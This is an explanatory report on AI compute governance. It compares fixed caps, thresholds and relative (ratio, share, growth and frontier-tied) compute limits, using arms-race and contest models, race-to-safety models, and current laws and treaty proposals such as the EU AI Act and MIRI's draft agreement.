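# Relative and fixed compute limits in AI races

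## What relative and fixed compute limits are

A compute limit is a rule about how much computing power a country, company or laboratory may use to develop or run artificial intelligence. A fixed limit is a number, such as 10^25 operations for one training run, that stays the same until someone amends it. A relative limit is a ratio or percentage of another quantity, such as a rival country's stock of chips, a company's own total computing power or the largest training run so far, so it changes when that quantity does.

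The naval powers of the 1920s used relative limits when they divided battleship tonnage by ratio. In AI policy, relative limits have come up in discussions of chip exports and pacing. American officials and legislators argue about how much computing power China may buy as a proportion of what the United States has. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses "pacing" to mean intervening to delay the date at which AI of a given capability exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose main compute rules are percentages, came out in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing.

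As of December 2026, no relative cap on compute is in force between any two states. The evidence about how such a cap would work therefore comes from older arms treaties, unilateral export rules, mathematical models of races, and untried proposals.

### Operations and chips

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that "compute" can mean either hardware (chips and the machines around them) or the amount of calculation that goes into a task, such as training a model. The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip calculates.

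The useful figure for hardware is the compute stock, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) defines for a country as its stock of AI processors, each weighted by how effective it is. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip counting as one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's cumulative total above 15 million.

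Time connects the two meanings, since fewer chips can perform the same number of operations by running longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, about 11,700 H100s would need one day, and the world's entire stock of AI chips in early 2026 would need about a minute if it could all be connected.

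Both quantities matter at the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest training runs at a given time. More training compute reliably lowers a model's error rate and, less predictably, adds new abilities. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Chips are also used to run models after training. Answering a single user takes very little computation, but a popular model's answers can together use several orders of magnitude more than its training did. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that a larger stock of chips allows more AI systems to do research, more experiments to run in parallel, and more AI workers to be used across the economy and potentially the military. Two countries could therefore obey the same limit on the size of a training run and still have very different capabilities.

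Whether someone has broken a compute limit can depend on the unit used. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures over the same twelve months. Raw compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because inference performance can improve much faster than raw speed. If a rule had allowed capacity to triple that year, the industry would have complied by the first measure but been well over the limit by the second.

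### Thresholds and caps

Developers who cross a compute threshold take on duties, such as reporting or testing, whereas a cap is a limit they are forbidden to cross. Most compute numbers legislators have written so far, including the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, are thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them as a filter to pick out models for a closer look, since training compute is only a rough guide to danger.

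MIRI's draft treaty has both a cap and a threshold. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and the governing body may monitor and pause them. (MIRI calls both numbers thresholds, but the upper one is a cap.) In a race, a threshold can add cost and delay, but developers who accept the duties can keep scaling up, so only a cap limits their growth.

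### The kinds of limit

Here, x stands for the compute of whoever the rule binds, counted in chips or operations. The limits people have proposed for AI take five basic forms.

- Fixed: x ≤ K. In MIRI's draft, K is 10^24 FLOP for any one training run.
- Tied to a rival: x ≤ r·y, where y is the rival's compute. US Representative John Moolenaar would approve chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's, so for China r is 1/10.
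- Tied to one's own total: c ≤ s·C, where C is all of a company's compute and c is the part that goes to capabilities research, the work of making models stronger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate the effect of setting s at 15 percent.
- Tied to one's own past: x(this year) ≤ g·x(last year). With g at 1.58, a developer could grow by 58 percent a year.
- Tied to the frontier: x ≤ f·M, where M is the largest training run to date; in a threshold, duties begin at f·M. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, study a threshold with f at 1/10, and their median forecast is that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

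In practice, these limits are less clear-cut. Moolenaar's rule, which AI Frontiers describes, turns American chip sales to China on and off but does not cap what China may own. Chips that China makes for itself count in the ratio but are not subject to the rule. The US government's rule of January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers buy. In that rule r is 1/2, but x and y are sales of one product, not each country's total stock of chips.

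A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities can also be set through minimum shares for other uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities. Both minimums are needed to guarantee that cap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides one stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and finds that capabilities arrive on the same dates as before when the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share. A safety minimum might therefore not slow capabilities at all unless the customers' share is also protected.

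Growth limits are easy to confuse with fixed limits that rise on a schedule. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a GPT-4-era essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed that training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is the 58 percent above. But its ceilings depend only on the date, since no model in year Y may exceed 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP. That makes it a fixed limit, because nothing a developer does can change the ceilings. GPT-4 was already over the limit, and according to the discussion under the essay, the schedule would have amounted to a moratorium until 2029. Under a growth limit, GPT-4 would have become the new base, and the next model could have used 58 percent more compute.

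If a limit tied to the frontier is a cap that binds everybody and f is below 1, nobody can lawfully set a new record, so M never changes and the limit is in effect fixed. If f is above 1, each new record raises the cap. This may be why limits tied to the frontier appear mostly as thresholds rather than caps. A relative limit can also be based on time instead of size. Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, the only models companies could use for their AI research would be those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

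### Races, and what a limit might steady

A race is a build-up in which each side responds to the other. Two companies are racing if each buys more chips because the other did, but not if both buy more because their customers want more, however fast they grow. The distinction matters because a relative limit can remove a side's reason to respond to a rival's growth, or give that side a legal right to respond.

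"Steadying" a race might mean limiting total compute, keeping the gap between rivals constant, or slowing the growth of compute. People often confuse these goals, and a rule can constrain one while leaving another unconstrained.

Suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 1 million, close to the ratio that AI Frontiers gives for the United States and China. A rule that fixes the ratio at ten to one would let both countries multiply their stocks by ten, raising the total from 11 million to 110 million and the absolute difference from 9 million to 90 million. Such a rule also requires both sides to accept the same ratio, because no pair of stocks can satisfy both if each insists on a lead. A fixed cap of 20 million each would limit the total to 40 million, but the smaller country could grow twentyfold and erase the other's lead, and the cap would not slow either country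 until it was reached. A growth limit of 58 percent a year would slow both countries and preserve the ratio as long as both used their full allowance, but it would set no ceiling, and a stock growing at that rate increases tenfold every five years.

A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research lets that research grow as a company's total compute grows. The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15 percent cap would immediately cut that work to less than a quarter of its former size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a company under the cap would regain its old level of capabilities compute in a little over twelve months, though it would still have far less than it would have had without the cap. Larsen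 and Dean expect the cap to delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research by AI becomes self-reinforcing, by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place.

### Three questions for every case

A limit set purely as a ratio doesn't bound total compute unless someone also fixes one of the two quantities. Fixed limits can also leave the total unbounded. A cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit the number of runs, and a cap on only the leading companies doesn't cover the chips they don't use, which are most of the world's chips according to Epoch AI's figures.

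Relative limits differ in who gains when the quantity they refer to rises. A fixed limit refers to no such quantity, so anyone who wants more room has to lobby for an amendment. Under a share cap, the company itself gains, because every additional chip it buys for customers increases its allowance for capabilities research. Under Moolenaar's rule, American chipmakers would have a reason to want more data centres at home, because each one would allow more sales to China. Growth limits reward using the whole allowance every year, even when it isn't needed, because using less lowers the base for the next year. A threshold tied to the frontier rises tenfold when a leading laboratory trains a model ten times larger than the last record, and its duties may then no longer apply to developers of middling models, even if those developers have changed nothing.

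The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and lists the size and speed of computing resources among the things to verify. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a stock that is hard to hide, and GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* bases much of its case for governing AI through compute on that fact. But a stock is easier to detect than to count. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Under a fixed limit, a country needs to know only whether its rival has exceeded it, but under a relative limit any error in the rival's total carries over to the country's own allowance, so an estimate 20 percent too high permits 20 percent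 too much.

The frontier is visible mainly after the fact. Kumar and Manning count released models, and they left 2024 out of their forecast data because their database lags releases by some months. A company's own total is the easiest of these quantities to measure, since the company can log every job that runs on its chips. A share cap also requires someone to decide which jobs are capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification and would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss actual capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that their basic accounting method would fail against companies with a strong motive to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could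 reduce the error to about 6 percent, which is still large relative to a cap of 15 percent.

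## What race models predict about ratio limits

The effect of a ratio limit depends on how the two sides react to each other. The best-known model of such reactions comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist who studied the causes of war. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write Richardson's equations as

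dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are two countries' stocks of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's stock grows. The first country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and k measures how strongly it reacts. It builds more slowly the more arms it already has, because they cost money to maintain, and a measures this restraint. The constant g covers every reason to build (or to disarm, if g is negative) that doesn't depend on the size of the rival's stock. Richardson had hostility in mind, but for chips g could equally be customer demand. The constants l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

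The stocks settle if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two countries' restraint (a and b) is greater than the product of their reactions (k and l). The first stock then settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If a, b, g and h are all 1, each stock settles at 2 when both countries react with a strength of 0.5, and at 10 when they react with a strength of 0.9. At 1.1, the stocks grow forever. Doubling g and h doubles the final stocks without making the system less stable.

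If kl is larger than ab but the countries are friendly enough for g and h to be negative, the outcome depends on where they start: small stocks shrink to zero and large ones grow without limit. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), Intriligator and Brito studied this kind of question in 1984 by asking when a build-up crosses a threshold instead of reaching a stable level.

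Slow reactions can also make a race unstable. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the equations, to allow for intelligence gathering, parliamentary debates and factory construction, and prove that a long enough delay destroys stability even when ab > kl. The stocks then swing around their resting point instead of settling there. With restraint at 1 a year and reactions at 0.5, the critical delay under their formula is just over a year. This result assumes that each country responds late to its own stock as well as its rival's. If it responds late only to its rival's, ab > kl is enough for stability however long the delay. The assumption that both responses are late seems closer to the chip business, where a buyer who changes plans may still have a year of earlier orders on the way.

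### Ratio goals and ratio caps

Richardson's model includes, as a special case, a country that wants a fixed multiple of its rival's stock. Suppose A has stock x and wants at least r times B's stock, y, while B wants at least s times A's. (In this section s is B's ratio, not a share of one company's compute.) A is content when x ≥ ry, and B is content when y ≥ sx. Together these imply x ≥ rsx, which a positive x satisfies only if rs ≤ 1. In that case, any ratio x/y from r to 1/s contents both.

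Suppose A moves toward its target, ry, at the rate a(ry − x), and B moves toward its target, sx, at the rate b(sx − y). Then k = ar and l = bs in Richardson's equations, so the stability condition ab > kl becomes rs < 1.

Suppose A wants ten times B's stock and B wants a fifth of A's. B would accept a much smaller stock than A's, but rs is still 10 × 1/5 = 2. Start with 10 million chips for A and 1 million for B. B builds up to 2 million, A replies with 20 million, B goes to 4 million and A to 40 million. Both stocks double every round, so after ten rounds they are about a thousand times larger. Real demands can conflict by a much smaller margin. At the Washington naval conference, the United States wanted a ratio of ten to six over Japan and Japan wanted seven to ten, which gives an rs of 7/6.

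The speed of such a race depends on how long a round takes. With one round a year, even the race in which stocks double would be slower than the 2.6-fold growth in raw AI compute that Li measured, so the race might be hard to spot from the totals alone.

Measurement errors can start a race between countries whose goals are compatible. Suppose A wants ten times B's stock and B wants a tenth of A's, so the product of their target ratios, rs, is exactly 1. If each overestimates the other's stock by 10 percent, each aims 10 percent too high and the effective rs rises to 1.21. The stocks then grow by about a fifth every round, although both countries already have what they want. Lower target ratios leave more room for error. If rs is 0.5, both countries can overestimate by 40 percent without starting a race.

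Caps reverse the inequalities. If A's stock x may be at most r times B's stock y, and y at most s times x, then x ≤ ry and y ≤ sx, so x ≤ rsx. Positive stocks are therefore impossible when rs is below 1.

| Value of rs | Goals: each side wants at least its ratio | Caps: each side may have at most its ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A range of ratios contents both | Only zero stocks comply |
| Exactly 1 | One ratio contents both | One ratio complies, at any level |
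| Above 1 | No stocks content both, and each round of replies multiplies them by rs | A range of ratios complies, at any level |

Mutual caps leave the total unbounded unless they force both sides to zero, but they can still hinder growth. When rs is 1, neither side can expand unless the other does too, so either can block its rival's growth by not expanding. When rs is above 1, they can expand in turns. If A may have twelve times B's stock and B a tenth of A's, rs is 1.2. A can then go from 10 million chips to 12 million, which lets B go from 1 million to 1.2 million, which lets A go to 14.4 million. Nothing forces them to do this, but two countries that both want more chips presumably will. A one-sided cap, like the 1935 agreement that held Germany to 35 percent of Britain's naval tonnage, lets the side without a cap decide how high both can go.

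A fixed ceiling on one side is enough to bound the total under mutual caps, and it also stops the race between incompatible goals. In the example where rs is 2, if A has a ceiling of 10 million, B stops at 2 million because it wants only a fifth of A's stock. A then has a five-to-one lead instead of the ten-to-one lead it wanted, and the arithmetic doesn't show why A would agree to that.

### How a fixed cap can raise spending

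The countries in Richardson's model react without planning. He thought people followed "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". Economists who model contests assume instead that each side works out what the other will do, and under that assumption a fixed cap can backfire.

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists competing for a political prize, such as a government contract. Whoever spends more wins, and the loser doesn't get the money back. Che and Gale also mention research and development contests as a use of the model. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 6 to the weaker one.

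Without a cap, both lobbyists choose their spending at random, because a rival who knew the amount could win by spending slightly more. The weaker lobbyist spends 1.8 on average and nothing 40 percent of the time. The stronger one spends 3 on average and wins 70 percent of the time. Expected total spending is 4.8, from the formula v₂(v₁ + v₂)/2v₁, where v₁ is the prize's value to the stronger lobbyist and v₂ is its value to the weaker one.

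If each lobbyist can spend at most 2.9, the stronger one can no longer outbid the weaker. An even chance at a prize worth 6 is worth 3, so the weaker lobbyist gains by always spending the full 2.9. The stronger one has to match it. Total spending rises to 5.8, about a fifth more than without a cap.

The cap raises expected spending only if it is between v₂(v₁ + v₂)/4v₁ and v₂/2, here 2.4 and 3. A looser cap makes no difference and a tighter one reduces spending. The range shrinks to nothing as the two values approach each other, so the effect requires unequal rivals. The more unequal they are, the larger the possible increase, though spending never quite doubles. Che and Gale suggest that limits on each firm's research spending could likewise raise total spending and make an innovation arrive sooner.

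The result also depends on the cap being rigid. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein showed that a cap has no effect if contestants can exceed it at a smoothly rising cost (described in Che and Gale, 2006, *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*). A fine for each extra chip would be a flexible cap of this kind, whereas a licensing system that refused the chips would be a rigid one. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine assume the politician prefers one lobbyist's position. In their model, once a cap binds, tightening it always lowers expected spending. Customers or governments that favour an established AI developer might play a role similar to that politician's.

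An unequal ratio would decide Che and Gale's lobbying contest in advance, whereas an equal cap makes it closer. If the weaker lobbyist could spend at most half of what the stronger one spent, it could never win, so it would spend nothing, and the stronger one could win by spending almost nothing. The weaker lobbyist would be no worse off than in the contest without a cap, where its expected profit is also zero. AI spending probably wouldn't collapse in the same way, because companies earn money from their chips whether or not they win the race.

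### Is a close race more dangerous?

A ratio limit fixes how far apart two rivals are, so it matters whether they take more care when they are close together or far apart. Models of AI races differ on this.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

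If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, or full safety if the lead is larger than e. At that level, the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety far enough to win. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives 20 percent safety and an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a tie makes disaster certain. In this model, a rule that kept one team well ahead would therefore be much safer than one that made the two teams equally capable.

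But enforcing a ratio requires each side to know what the other has, and in this model that knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

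In Armstrong's model, a team that is far behind can't win, so it has no reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard can still win. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build is riskier than deploying one well within its knowledge. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

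If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology probably wouldn't work, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity and the laggard's chance of success are both high, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues find that catching up makes the race safer in that case, because the former laggard can get the same performance at less risk. They add that overall risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that gambling is hopeless. For bitter rivals, middling ratios may therefore be the most dangerous, and two to one could be worse than either parity or ten to one.

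The gap also affects whether rivals can reach a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap lies in a middle range.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and they find dangers both when the states are nearly level and when one is further ahead. Nearly level states both race unless they think that losing control of AI would be extremely harmful, in which case both prefer to pause. When one state has a clearer lead, in some cases the leader pauses while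 the laggard, seeing a slim chance of overtaking, keeps racing.

The best case for parity comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from standing still to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let p be the pace of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − p)(α − β), firms that start level can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − p)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. In between, either constant racing or a slower pace can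 last. With p = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and joint restraint begins when the two are tied. A rule that held the follower at a tenth of the leader's capability would prevent that tie. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a rule, however, and a leader with no close rival might slow down anyway.

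Much of the disagreement between the models stems from whether rivals can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so at parity each has a strong incentive to undercut the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and speed up again at any time, which makes speeding up first less attractive. When firms delay revealing new capabilities, pacing becomes harder to sustain. Parity therefore looks safer the faster each side can detect a breach and react to it.

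All of these race models measure the gap in capability or knowledge, which a compute ratio controls only indirectly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past algorithmic improvements would have been possible under various caps on operations or hardware, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Two countries could keep a ten-to-one ratio in chips while the gap between their AI systems closed.

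### A constant ratio with growing stocks

An agreement can become harder to keep even if the compute ratio and the capability gap both stay constant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while the leader is six months ahead. Each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the ratio never changes.

A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it advances partly by learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. A secret programme started a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7, because it would have more compute. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and neither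 country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With the payoffs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worth its cost 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.9 months.

If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. A fixed ceiling on the follower's compute would stop its catch-up time from shrinking, which a ratio limit can't do while both sides' compute is growing.

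Gan's model also counts against parity in compute. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too short a window for the agreement to begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement possible again. The exact dates mean little, since Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but the window shrinks over time in every variant that has one at the start.

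*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same framework to limits on the share of compute that companies devote to capabilities research. In the model, three competing companies each use 50 percent of their compute for this research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all used the common share that would be best for the three together, the same progress would take 69 months. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months to the original 18, because total compute keeps growing.

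A common share of about 0.06 percent produces the long delay, but only if every rival is bound by the rule. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a foreign follower that keeps racing, and it overtakes the three companies after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the companies would have to spend at least 0.85 percent, roughly fourteen times as much.

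## Fixed FLOP thresholds and thresholds tied to the frontier

The compute thresholds in current AI laws are fixed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

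The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, which can call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to regulate only a few. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an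 internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties at 10^26. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that threshold and is no longer in force.

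### Proposed caps

Scholefield, Martin and Barten found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that treaty proposals generally start regulating at lower thresholds than these laws do, and many add a ban at a higher threshold. One of the first drafts, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have required states to regulate developers above 10^21 FLOP and to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would have banned GPT-4, which was already on sale and which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The parties would have met at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expected would need to be lowered as algorithms improved.

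MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap at the same level but lets people keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, so no government could recall them all. A treaty could still prevent large modifications, so the draft forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP and counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

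MIRI based these thresholds more on caution than on any measurement of danger. It says that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can't reliably know what a model can do until they have trained it. The ban therefore begins somewhat below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP, about a week of training on 16 H100s, which a hobbyist is unlikely to reach by accident.

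Other advocates of a ban would set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. MIRI's limit is the lowest. Another proposal sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and two set it at 10^27. One of those two is *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, whose limit is a thousand times as high as Miotti's from about two years earlier.

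How a fixed cap compares with the current frontier determines whether it reverses AI development or stops it near its present level. The largest run with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list of models through mid-2025 is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would have let developers use about twice as much compute as Grok-3, while a ban above 10^24 would have ruled out new runs several hundred times smaller than Grok-3's.

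Both proposals that set a limit of 10^27 operations also cap how fast a computing cluster may run. *A Narrow Path* sets this cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so in practice the speed cap would constrain developers first. The other proposal, by Anthony Aguirre, allows ten times the speed, so a cluster could reach the limit on operations in about four months.

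### Why fixed numbers age

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Both MIRI documents cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. Even at the threefold rate, a developer at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 after one year of progress.

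To keep the same capabilities out of reach, a limit would have to fall threefold a year too. In a little over four years, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the level at which MIRI's draft only begins monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

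A falling limit becomes harder to enforce, because smaller clusters can break it. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so their agreement also restricts research on better algorithms and allows runs in the monitored band to use only techniques on an approved list. If these restrictions worked, the parties would not have to keep lowering the limit.

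The draft treaty makes urgent changes fairly easy. The head of its technical body could alter the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The EU's experience suggests that this pace is optimistic, since the Commission still hasn't amended its threshold, though it can do so without a new treaty or a foreign government's consent.

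Regular amendments would also miss changes in what developers use compute for. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Developers have since put much more compute into reasoning training, a later stage that teaches models to work through problems step by step. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

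Using compute for reasoning training can improve a model far more than using the same amount for extra pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting the model compute for longer before it answered, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover.

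Some of the compute that shapes a model is used to train or run other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and regulators typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Regulators differ on synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. The EU counts the compute used to generate it, but Biden's order didn't. For Microsoft's phi-4, that compute came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

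Epoch AI still thinks thresholds are useful as a first filter, since the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. Caps are a harder case because a regulator can designate a model that a threshold missed, as the EU can, but a cap that misses a dangerous model has already failed by the time anyone notices.

### How many models cross a fixed threshold

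Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower thresholds, but even an unchanged threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover. They started from the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

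They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern they found in data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 90 percent of training compute, models in the next tenfold band use about 9 percent, and so on. They filled each band with randomly drawn models until the band's compute was used up, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals for 2028.

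| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, released that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The first three rows are running totals, but the last counts only one year's releases, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, roughly three times as many as a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover that year.

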